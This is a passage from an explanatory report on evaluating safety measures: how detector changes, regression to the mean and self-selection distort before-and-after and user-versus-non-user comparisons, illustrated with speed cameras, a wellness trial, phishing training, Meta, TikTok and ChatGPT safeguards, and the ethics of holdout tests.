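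A change in the detector could also affect a figure like OpenAI's 65%, which describes replies within the conversations that its system picks out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such replies are bad. If a more sensitive detector adds 1,000 replies from milder conversations, 10 of them bad, the rate of bad replies drops from 10% to 5.5%. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company can avoid the problem by keeping a random sample of conversations from before the launch and running the same version of the detector and grader on conversations from before and after it.

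### New users and bad months

A company's users can change as well. Suppose a fifth of them are teenagers, and that each week 0.4% of teenagers and 0.1% of adults have a harmful conversation. The overall rate is 0.16%. If many adults sign up and teenagers become a tenth of users, the overall rate falls to 0.13%, although nobody's risk has changed. The company can detect this by measuring the rate for teenagers and adults separately, provided it knows which users are teenagers. It can't do the same for characteristics it doesn't record, such as whether someone has recently lost a job.

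Companies also tend to introduce safety measures when things have been going unusually badly, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A well-studied example is British speed cameras, which the authorities usually put where there had been many accidents.

If 1,000 identical road junctions each average three serious accidents every three years, about 84 of them will have six or more in a particular three-year period by chance. Those 84 will average 6.6. If the council then installs an ineffective safety measure at each of them, accidents there will still fall by about 55% over the next three years, back to the average of three.

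Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, measured how much of this there was at 62 real cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. They broke down the change in accidents within 500 metres of the cameras:

| Source of the change | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | −5% | −18% |
| National trend | +4% | −5% |
| Less traffic past the camera | −5% | −5% |
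| Slower or more careful driving | −19% | −6% |
| Observed change | −26% | −34% |

(The first column does not quite add up because of rounding.) The cameras reduced all injury accidents by about a quarter. But more than half of the fall in fatal and serious accidents was regression to the mean. The cameras accounted for only 11 percentage points of the fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise.

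To make this estimate, Mountain and colleagues had to work out how many accidents each site would normally have. They took a weighted average of the number on record and the number predicted by a model of similar roads with similar traffic:

```
expected = α × predicted + (1 − α) × recorded
α = 1 / (1 + predicted / K)
```

K is larger when similar roads have more similar accident rates. Suppose K is 2, the model predicts 2 accidents and the site had 4. Then α is ½, and the site would normally have 3, so accidents should fall by 25% without a camera. If the model predicts 20 and the site had 40, the expected number is about 38, and the fall is only 5%. A small count is a less reliable measure of how dangerous a site is, so regression to the mean is stronger for rarer accidents.

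Official figures for camera sites were often not corrected for regression to the mean. In June 2004 the British government told Parliament that deaths and serious injuries at these sites had fallen by 40% (Hansard, 2004). Mountain and colleagues point out that the evaluation behind this figure made no such correction. Transport Scotland later acknowledged the same omission in its annual comparisons, which covered more than 400 sites. The RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) summarises a later analysis that did make the correction and found 14% fewer injury collisions near 551 cameras.

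If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal intent across ChatGPT, chance would typically change that number by only about 0.1%. Regression to the mean is a bigger problem when a company counts rare events, such as deaths linked to its product, or looks at one small country. But large products can also have temporary spikes with real causes, such as news of a celebrity's suicide. If a company launches a crisis prompt at the peak, the prompt will seem to work because the rate would fall anyway as the news fades.

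Harm can also move to places where it isn't counted. Some of the fall in accidents near the cameras happened because drivers took other roads, and Mountain and colleagues warn that accidents may have increased on those roads. A chatbot user who tires of the same helpline message may likewise switch to a rival with fewer safeguards. The company could at least count how many people stop using its product soon after they see the message.

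### What happened when Meta relaxed enforcement

The same problems arise when a company weakens a safety measure and harm goes up. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would reduce mistaken removals of posts. It switched off some automated systems that were making too many errors, required more confidence before removing a post, and relied more on users' reports for less severe violations.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), this halved mistaken removals in the United States. Meanwhile, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise to increased sharing of this content and to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

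Meta also acted against less content in several policy areas that quarter. Anyone who measured harm by the number of removals would have thought the platform was getting safer.

Meta's later reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the most recent *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), continue the series:

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
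|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half. If Meta's explanations are right, much of the increase came from a change in labelling and from events in the news rather than from the relaxed enforcement. But Meta also acknowledged in the first two quarters of 2025 that its own policy had exposed people to more violent content. Because Meta had little to gain from admitting this, the acknowledgement is fairly good evidence that the policy had this effect, though not of how large the effect was.

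Prevalence hardly changed in most other categories in early 2025, which Meta emphasised when it reported making fewer mistakes. The old enforcement may still have been useful, because prevalence could also have held steady if weaker enforcement let more violating content through while people happened to post less of it. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the figures understate the problem because Meta had also narrowed its definition of a violation.

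### What an interrupted time series adds

A company can improve on a simple before-and-after comparison by using many months of data. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the months before the launch, extends it past the launch, and checks whether the actual rate departs from it. The simplest version is

```
rate in month t = a + b × t + c × (0 before launch, 1 after)
                    + d × (months since launch)
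```

Here b is the trend before the launch, c is any sudden jump or drop at the launch, and d is any change in slope afterwards.

Suppose the logged harm rate falls steadily by 0.01 percentage points a month, from 0.30% in January to 0.19% in December, and the company launches a crisis prompt that has no effect at the start of July. The average rate is 0.275% in the first half of the year and 0.215% in the second, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows a 22% fall. But the rate continued on its existing path after the launch, so c and d are both zero, and the time-series analysis attributes none of the fall to the prompt.

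With several years of data, the analyst can allow for seasonal changes, such as those around school holidays. Millions of users don't make up for a short series, because the same events can affect all of them at once. Six months of data could easily show a downward trend that is due only to chance.

A fall in collisions can partly reflect regression to the mean even after adjustment for trend and season, as the evaluation of Britain's national speed camera programme shows. The evaluation covered more than 4,000 sites, and researchers could also correct for regression to the mean at 216 of them, all urban. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reports that fatal and serious collisions at the mobile cameras in this group fell by 51.6% after allowing for trend alone, but by only 17.6% after also allowing for regression to the mean. At fixed cameras, the figures were 38.9% and 23.5%.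 These 216 sites were not typical of the programme, and Allsop still concluded that the cameras had saved about 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004.

The trend adjustment failed to remove regression to the mean because the baseline often overlapped with the bad years that had led to a site getting a camera. A longer history would have helped. A chatbot company with three years of weekly figures could see that the month before a launch was unusual and would not treat it as the normal level.

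Even a long record of the harm rate before launch cannot show that a safety measure caused a drop if something else changed at the same time. A new detector, a sudden influx of users or a move to a rival chatbot can each produce the same drop. Tracking a second topic can help detect some of these changes. If the same detector also tracks conversations about gambling, and those fall in the same week as conversations about suicide, the crisis prompt is probably not the reason.

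A second series would not separate the effects of two safety measures that act on the same conversations. OpenAI was testing its rerouting by 28 September 2025 and updated the model on 3 October, so even an analyst with years of daily data would have had only about a week to measure the effect of the rerouting alone.

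## When users choose, or trigger, their own exposure to a safety measure

A before-and-after comparison can go wrong because much else changes between the two periods. A company can avoid this by comparing people with and without a safety measure during the same weeks. But users have to switch on an opt-in measure, such as a parental control, and a triggered measure, such as a crisis prompt, appears only when someone's behaviour looks risky. In both cases, the people exposed to the measure would probably have had a different harm rate from everyone else even without it.

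This selection bias can make a measure look better or worse than it is, depending on who ends up exposed.

### A control that careful families switch on

In a hypothetical trial, a chatbot company offers a parental control to a million randomly chosen families and withholds it from another million. Of the families offered the control, 20% switch it on, and these are the more careful families. Without the control, 0.5% of them would have a teenager who came to harm that year, compared with 1.5% of the families who leave it off. The control cuts the careful families' rate by a tenth, to 0.45%.

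| Group | Families | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the control, switched it on | 200,000 | 900 | 0.45% |
| Offered the control, left it off | 800,000 | 12,000 | 1.50% |
| Offered the control, everyone | 1,000,000 | 12,900 | 1.29% |
| Held out, everyone | 1,000,000 | 13,000 | 1.30% |

A company that compared users of the control with non-users would find harm rates of 0.45% and 1.50%, and could announce that the control reduces harm by 70%. The control accounts for 0.05 percentage points of the 1.05-point gap, and selection bias accounts for the other 1.00.

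The holdout gives the right answer after the usual correction for non-compliance, which here means dividing by the 20% of families who switched the control on:

```
intention-to-treat effect = 1.29% − 1.30%          = −0.01 points
effect on the exposed     = −0.01 / 0.20           = −0.05 points
lift                      = −0.05 / (0.45 + 0.05)  = −10%
```

But a real test of this size would probably not detect the effect. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such groups by about 160 harms, and the control prevented only 100. To detect the effect reliably, the company would need about 20 million families in each group. It would need only about 310,000 in each if it waited for families to ask for the control, then randomly gave it to half of them immediately and to the rest later. However, half of the parents would then have to wait for a protection they had just requested.

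Some parents will switch the control on because they have found something alarming on their child's phone. If all adopters were families like these, and 4.5% of them would have had a child come to harm without the control, the same control would lower their rate to 4.05%. That is 2.7 times the rate among non-users, so the control would appear to nearly triple harm even though it had reduced it. Real adopters are presumably a mixture of careful and alarmed families, and the log doesn't record the proportions.

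### A prompt that finds people in danger

The direction of the bias is easier to guess with a triggered measure, because engineers design the trigger to find people at high risk. Suppose a detector selects 1% of users for a crisis prompt. Without the prompt, 10% of these users would come to harm, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The prompt cuts the selected users' rate of harm by a fifth, to 8%.

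| Group | Users | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the prompt | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Did not trigger it | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Held out, would have seen the prompt | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Held out, would not have triggered it | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |

People who saw the prompt came to harm 80 times as often as people who did not, even though the prompt had prevented 200 harms. A news story based only on that comparison could make the prompt look dangerous.

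People who saw the prompt came to harm 80 times as often as everyone else, but the prompt still helped them, because without it the ratio would have been 100. If the ratio without the prompt would have been 60, a ratio of 80 would mean that the prompt was hurting them. The company can tell these cases apart with a would-have-triggered log, which supplies the third row of the table. The log shows that these people would have come to harm at a rate of 10% without the prompt, compared with 8% with it, so the true reduction is a fifth.

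A more accurate detector makes the comparison more misleading. Suppose engineers halve the number of people who see the prompt but still reach all 1,000 who would have come to harm. The prompt still prevents a fifth of those harms, but people who see it now come to harm about 160 times as often as everyone else.

Comparing the same people before and after they saw the prompt is likely to make it look more helpful than it is, because of regression to the mean. A crisis prompt tends to appear on one of the worst days of someone's month, so they would probably be doing better afterwards even without it. A triggered measure can therefore look harmful when the company compares people who saw it with other people, and helpful when it compares them with their earlier selves. Neither result is strong evidence of whether the measure works.

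### Who joined the Illinois wellness programme

We assumed above that the families were careful, but researchers running a trial of a wellness programme at the University of Illinois could check who opted in and how far that distorted the results. Jones, Molitor and Reif (*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*) recruited 4,834 employees in 2016, invited a random 3,300 to join the programme, and barred the other 1,534. Those who joined had a health screening and filled in a questionnaire about their habits. They could then take classes such as tai chi and weight management, with paid time off and cash rewards.

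In the first year, 56% of the invited employees completed the screening and questionnaire, which the researchers counted as taking part. In the 13 months before the programme, these participants' medical spending was $115 a month lower than that of invited employees who stayed out, a large gap given the average of $479. They had also used the campus gym more and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have entered a local running event.

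Participants had taken slightly more sick leave than non-participants and were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week. They were also more likely to have had at least some medical spending, so the programme missed some of the healthiest employees as well as the most expensive ones. Healthier people tended to join, but an analyst who relied on that pattern to predict the bias for every outcome could easily get some of them wrong.

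Jones and colleagues then analysed the invited group as if nobody had run an experiment, comparing participants with non-participants both with and without adjusting for a large set of characteristics, including past behaviour, health, pay and job satisfaction. The table shows the estimated effects of taking part after one year.

| Outcome | Experiment | Participants compared with non-participants | The same comparison, adjusted |
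|---|---|---|---|
| Left the job | −2.2 points | −8.0 points | −6.3 points |
| Medical spending per month | +$18 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Entered the local running event | +0.3 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | −0.1 | +3.5 | +2.2 |

None of the four experimental effects was statistically significant, while all four of the simple differences were. Adjustment removed more than half of the error for running, perhaps because the researchers knew who had run before, but less than a third for spending and job exits.

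Carroll gives the rates of job exits in a column for The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. Over the year, 10.8% of everyone invited to the programme left their jobs, against 12.0% of the employees who were barred from it. Dividing that difference by the share of invited employees who took part gives a reduction of about 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 1. After 30 months, employees in the two randomised groups were leaving at practically the same rate. An employer who compared only participants with non-participants over the year could have concluded that the programme halved staff turnover, because 7.2% of participants left and 15.4% of non-participants did.

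Someone who is looking for another job has little reason to sit through a health screening. The timing of the screenings may also explain part of the gap. They took place over five weeks, and anyone who resigned before attending one counted as a non-participant who had left. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it compared people who had set up a safety measure with people who had not, and included everyone who deleted their account in the first week. Adopters would seem more loyal because people have to stay long enough to adopt a measure.

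The observational comparison missed one effect that the experiment found. Invited employees were 5.7 percentage points more likely than uninvited employees to think that management cared about health and safety. Within the invited group, participants and non-participants hardly differed on this, perhaps because the invitation itself improved people's opinion of management, whether or not they accepted it. If so, it would be a mistake to divide the 5.7-point difference by the share who took part, because the invitation would have affected people who never joined.

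### Would regression have been good enough?

Some researchers objected to Jones and colleagues' conclusions. Goetzel argued that statistical methods such as regression, the kind of adjustment in the last column of the table, are better than randomised trials for evaluating wellness programmes. Goetzel also thought that a more intensive programme, with higher participation and a longer follow-up, might have had larger effects. Pesis-Katz and colleagues similarly pointed out how much programmes vary, and cited an observational study in which programme participants had better cardiovascular health.

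Researchers can have good practical reasons to use regression. Employers usually introduce a wellness programme for the whole company at once, which leaves no holdout group. Carroll, who sides with the trial, accepts that experiments are sometimes unethical or too expensive, or end before the benefits could appear. A regression can also use data from many employers over many years.

In *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*, Jones, Molitor and Reif reply that they tried the critics' method on their own data and it gave the wrong answer, even with a comprehensive set of demographic details and health risks. This reply is strong because they had the experimental result to check the method against. The difficulty of running a trial is a reason to want regression to work, but it isn't evidence that it does. *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs* (Reif, Jones and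 Molitor, 2020) applies the same argument to the cardiovascular study, which also relied on people who had chosen to take part.

The critics have a stronger case about how far the result generalises, and the researchers agree that a different programme might do better. Only 39% of eligible employees enrolled in the trial, and they were already more likely to run and had lower medical costs than those who ignored the invitation. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the most reluctant staff. However, longer follow-up has not supported the critics so far. *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports no significant effects on physical measurements, diagnoses or use of health care after 24 months, although 92% of participants offered the programme had a primary care doctor by then, compared with 86% of the others.

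Self-selection does not fully explain why wellness programmes looked so effective in earlier studies. The trial's confidence intervals excluded 94 of 112 previous estimates of effects on medical spending and absence. Those 94 included 21 of the 22 estimates from randomised trials, which self-selection into the programme cannot explain. Jones and colleagues suspect publication bias, and estimate that a study without a significant result was a third as likely to be published as one showing significant savings.

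### Training that appears after a mistake

Phishing training is a good test of a triggered measure. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied this in a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health, a large health care organisation. For eight months, more than 19,500 employees each received one fake email a month, from a set of ten.

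The organisation randomly divided employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw training. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or tailored to the email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. The system recorded clicks in every group, so it also recorded who in the control group would have had training.

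Without that control group, the results would have been very hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five tests had to take an intensive course. Over the next five tests, these employees still failed more often than their colleagues. They were already the people most likely to click, so the result does not show that the course was useless.

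Comparing failure rates over time would have been no better, because they varied widely with the email's subject. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email before the training and the password email after it could have reported a 94% improvement even if the training had no effect.

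The randomised comparison showed a small benefit. Averaged across the ten emails, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group, which Ho and colleagues round to 2%. After allowing for differences between emails and months, they estimated that employees in a training group were 9.5% less likely to fail. This is the effect of being assigned to a training group, so it includes many employees who never saw any training because they had not yet clicked. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

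Most people who saw the training ignored it. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Much of the benefit probably came from people realising that they had just fallen for a test. The control group saw an error page with no mention of the test.

The result was much more encouraging among employees who finished the phishing training. Those who completed at least one interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were shown interactive training but never finished it. But the study did not randomise who finished, and those who did may have been more careful with email anyway.

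Ho and colleagues offer an argument against that explanation. People who completed the static training did no better than people who abandoned it. If finishing were only a sign of carefulness, it should have predicted fewer failures in that group too. This is decent evidence, but finishing the static page took only a click on a button at the bottom, so it may have been a weaker sign of carefulness. For the general version of the training, 33% of static sessions ended in completion and only 16% of interactive ones. (For the tailored version the two rates were almost the same, which counts against this objection.)

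Random assignment allows one more check. If finishing the interactive exercise helps and finishing the static page does not, everyone assigned to the interactive versions should do slightly better on average. The failure rates were about 12.0% for the interactive groups and 12.1% for the static groups. But so few people finished that even a real 19% benefit would have produced a gap of only a few tenths of a percentage point, so this check can't settle the matter. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the 19% reflects selection, and whether other employees would benefit if persuaded to finish. Randomly encouraging some of them to finish would help answer both questions.

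The organisation also required every employee to take a general security course once a year. The timing depended largely on when someone had joined, so careful people were less able to select themselves into the recently trained group. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. They conclude that the course provides little protection, which is plausible because earlier research found that such knowledge fades within months. But the comparison alone cannot rule out a benefit that lasts all year, because recency would make no difference in that case either.

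### ChatGPT's parental controls and trusted contacts

ChatGPT's parental controls are opt-in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, either the parent or the teenager invites the other to connect their accounts, and the controls start to work after the other accepts. Families in which this goes smoothly may have had fewer problems to begin with, but others will connect their accounts because something has already gone wrong. On balance, teenagers with connected accounts are probably at lower risk than teenagers whose parents have never heard of the controls, though that is a guess.

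The controls also include a triggered measure, in which OpenAI alerts the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. Linked teenagers may look safer than unlinked ones even if the controls do nothing. Comparisons among linked teenagers have the opposite bias, because those whose parents received an alert will almost certainly look worse off than the rest, even if the alerts help a great deal.

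OpenAI has published very little that bears on either comparison. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published five months after the controls appeared, reports "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no figures. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes additional controls and alerts, and includes statistics on how teenagers use ChatGPT for learning, but none on whether fewer of them have come to harm. Engagement shows that some families want the controls, but it doesn't show whether the controls reduce harm. In the Illinois trial, 56% of invited employees took part, yet the programme had no detectable effect on their health.

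There is more evidence about whether the alerts arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute received none from its newly linked test accounts, and the few it received came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute took this as a sign that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts, according to *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026). According to a South Korean news report, *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026), the company objected that a new link takes some hours to become active.

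Both explanations could fit the results, because an account with weeks of history has also had time for its link to start working. The testers could tell them apart by waiting a few days before sending anything sensitive from a new account. Even if OpenAI is right, some parents will have linked accounts during a crisis, and for them a delay of several hours matters.

*ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that campaigners at the Centre for Countering Digital Hate found that alerts varied across the four countries where they tested teenage accounts. Tests like these avoid self-selection because the testers decide which accounts to link. They show that switching on the controls does not guarantee an alert. An analyst who treated every linked account as exposed to alerts would include many families who would never have received one, and would therefore underestimate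 the effect of a working alert.

Trusted Contact is a similar measure for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the detector later finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a short message that leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour.

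OpenAI justifies the feature by citing expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. That is a good reason to build it, but it also makes a comparison between people who use it and people who don't hard to trust. To switch it on, a user has to nominate somebody who is willing to accept. People with nobody to ask, who are at higher risk according to the same guidance, all end up in the comparison group. Enrolled users could therefore have a lower suicide rate than everyone else even if OpenAI never sent a message. However, some people will enrol because they have been suicidal before, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

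Evaluating the messages themselves would be harder still, because human reviewers choose the most serious cases. To find the right comparison group in a holdout, reviewers would have to assess held-out users the same way and record whom they would have contacted, without contacting them. The announcement includes expert endorsements but no outcome data, which is understandable for a feature that was just launching.

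### Crisis prompts and age prediction

OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT's crisis prompts cover the chatbot's replies and do not compare people who saw the helpline with similar people who did not.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found that, after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. If the failure rate is similar in real conversations, many people at risk never see a referral. Those people would still be a doubtful comparison group, because the chatbot is probably more likely to miss people who hint at their distress than people who state it plainly.

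OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that automatically estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age, and the times of day when the user is active. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, or its prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra protections against content such as graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company has placed these users in the teen version since August. Adults misclassified as under 18 can restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie.

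Users don't opt in, but the bias remains, and its direction depends on which accounts are compared. Comparing protected accounts with all other accounts mostly means comparing teenagers with adults. Suppose 0.4% of teenagers and 0.1% of adults would have a harmful conversation each week without the protections. If the protections cut the teenage rate by a quarter, to 0.3%, it would still be three times the adult rate, and the protections would look harmful.

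Comparing protected teenagers with unprotected ones could make the protections look more effective than they are. The unprotected teenagers are those who registered as adults and whom the model has failed to identify, and teenagers who lie about their age to avoid restrictions may well take more risks in general. In the Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged their age.

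The protected group also changes as adults leave it. If half of its members were adults at launch, and all of those adults later verified their age and left, the group's harm rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.4% even if the protections had no effect. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this rise that the protections had stopped working.

OpenAI says it is using the rollout to learn which signals make age prediction more accurate. When it announced the system, it gave no accuracy figures and no estimate of how many teenagers the protections had kept from harm.

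## Withholding a safety measure from some users: practice and ethics

A company can avoid the selection bias that affects opt-in and triggered measures by randomly choosing which users go without them for a time. Social media platforms have tested several safety measures this way, but outsiders learned about some of the tests only from leaks and lawsuits.

### Holding out posts

Meta's *Integrity holdouts* (2026) describes how the company delays enforcement on a small subset of rule-breaking posts to measure what its enforcement achieves. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. The version dated 9 March 2026 gives a maximum delay of 28 days, while an undated version, otherwise worded the same, gives 7 days. The undated version is probably older, which would mean that Meta has quadrupled the maximum delay.

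Suppose a platform finds a million rule-breaking posts in a month, leaves a random 1% of them up for a week, and removes the rest at once. If the posts left up get an average of 300 views each in that week, removal prevents about 300 views per post, or about 297 million views across the 990,000 posts removed.

If a platform leaves up a random 1% of the posts it would normally remove, it cannot learn whether removal makes people safer, because no group of users has a noticeably different experience. Someone who would have come across 50 of these posts without removals now sees half of one on average, and so does everyone like them. If the platform held out a random 1% of users instead, it would have two groups to compare, but each held-out user like this would see all 50 posts. The total number of harmful views is about the same either way, but randomising posts spreads the risk across all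 users, which seems fairer.

A holdout of posts also doesn't measure deterrence. If Meta stopped removing hate speech altogether, people would probably post more of it, but leaving up a small sample doesn't reproduce that effect. Because Meta excludes severe violations from its holdouts, they can't measure what enforcement achieves against the posts that do the most harm per view.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply

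*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a randomised experiment on Twitter with a message that appears when someone is about to send an offensive reply and lets them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter randomly assigned users to a group the first time they wrote a reply that would trigger the message, so the holdout contained only people who would otherwise have seen it.

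The test ran for six weeks in early 2021 with 219,052 users, half of them in the holdout. Users in the holdout sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies each, and users who got the prompt sent 5.80, which is 6.4% fewer (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 9%). The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt does not seem to have driven people out of conversations.

The result also shows that, even in a simple case, an estimate from logs can be about 50% too high. Users cancelled 9% of the replies that triggered a prompt and revised another 22%. If Twitter had counted each of these as an offensive reply averted, it would have claimed about 66,000, whereas the comparison with the holdout gives about 44,000. Some people presumably revised a reply but left it just as offensive.

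One weakness is that the same algorithm triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies. Human labellers agreed with 95% of its decisions in an earlier sample, but a user who learned to word insults so that the algorithm missed them would still appear to have improved. However, Katsaros and colleagues also found that prompted users received fewer offensive replies from other people, who had no prompt to evade.

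Twitter's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the test beforehand, and staff ran an exercise to look for ways it could go wrong. Nobody outside the company had to approve it. The harm fell mostly on people outside the experiment, who received the offensive replies. If the prompt works as well as the estimate suggests, it would have prevented about 44,000 of these replies from users in the holdout.

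### Ranking limits in countries at risk

*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan from Facebook's Societal Violence team, proposed testing three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in a crisis. Facebook would limit how fast a post could travel along a chain of reshares, show people fewer reshares of reshares, or stop using a ranking model based on further sharing. The test was to run for a month in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk, excluding the US. The three test conditions would together cover 3% of users, and another 1% would be the control group.

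Like that 1%, the 96% of users outside the experiment would not have got the new limits from it, so it would be misleading to say that Facebook planned to withhold protection from the 1%. A critic could more reasonably ask why Facebook was still testing limits that the team described as having "proven effects" on misinformation, and why it planned to measure growth alongside harm.

The comments on the plan partly answer the first question. An employee noticed that the linked evidence about reshares came only from the US, and asked for data from the countries concerned. A colleague replied that Facebook had already limited reshares of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found this effective against inflammatory content. They also linked to some analysis for India and Indonesia, and said the experiment would give "more robust data". Counting the harm might have been difficult, though.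 According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Facebook had no misinformation classifiers in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, all of which it had put in its highest risk category.

The leaked document contains no results. A later US study gives a further reason for testing. It found that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect people's beliefs, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. A limit on resharing could therefore change what people see without changing what they think, although it might affect violence in a crisis differently.

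### TikTok's holdout of 15 million people

The most controversial case is a test that TikTok began in 2021, after it changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful videos. TikTok kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on a confidential company document. According to the report, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning worse at keeping people on the app.

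The holdout included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. According to TikTok's own review, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". The review also found that 73% of the videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles, and that almost 10% broke the company's rules.

Nobody can know whether he would have lived in the other group. At the national suicide rate, about 2,100 of any 15 million Americans would die by suicide in a year, so a holdout this large would include such deaths even if the safer feed made no difference. But the case against TikTok doesn't depend on proving that the old feed killed anyone, because the company had built something to protect people from a particular kind of feed and left 15 million people without it to answer a question about engagement.

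That choice of outcome removes the best justification for a holdout. If TikTok had been unsure whether the new algorithm protected people, it could have compared the two groups' exposure to harmful videos or surveyed them about their mood. It also seems to have held out far more people than it needed. Even if the standard deviation of viewing time is twice the average, detecting a 1% change takes about 630,000 users in each group.

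New York's attorney general, who is suing TikTok, argues that the company gave these users a product it had "made less safe by design". Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The two sides are using different baselines. The held-out users lost nothing they had the week before the test, but they went without a protection that TikTok gave everyone else and could have given them.

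The lawsuit also describes a test that is harder to defend, involving Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. It alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who switched the tool on a version that did nothing, then compared time on the app and advertising revenue (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

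This design is statistically excellent because it identifies the people who chose the measure in both groups, which a company usually can't do with an opt-in measure. But it deceives people who have just asked for help with their feed. A TikTok product manager objected at the time that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". A waiting list would have provided the same comparison without deceiving anyone.

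Two US senators have since asked TikTok for a list of every experiment in which it "withheld, disabled, delayed, or reduced a safety feature", with the number of minors in each (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok's safety experiment*). They also asked why the company had included minors at all (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). The request is reasonable after what Bloomberg found. But such a list would include a careful two-week test of whether a crisis prompt saves lives, and omit a prompt that a company launched for everyone without checking whether it worked. If companies conclude that only running tests can get them into trouble, they will test less.

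### What AI companies have published

No AI company appears to have published the results of a holdout of a safety measure, though one may have run such a test privately. Green, Gully and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, note that experiments on live platforms almost always take place inside the companies and that much of this work goes unpublished. They also cite a review of 223 studies of measures against misinformation, in which only one study tried to link a measure to people's later real-world behaviour.

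Outside testers such as the Youth AI Safety Institute have filled part of the gap, but their tests can't show how a working measure helps families.

The closest thing to a holdout is an academic study that withheld the chatbot itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The study did not test any particular safeguard, but it shows that researchers can run a randomised test of a chatbot's effect on people without the company's help.

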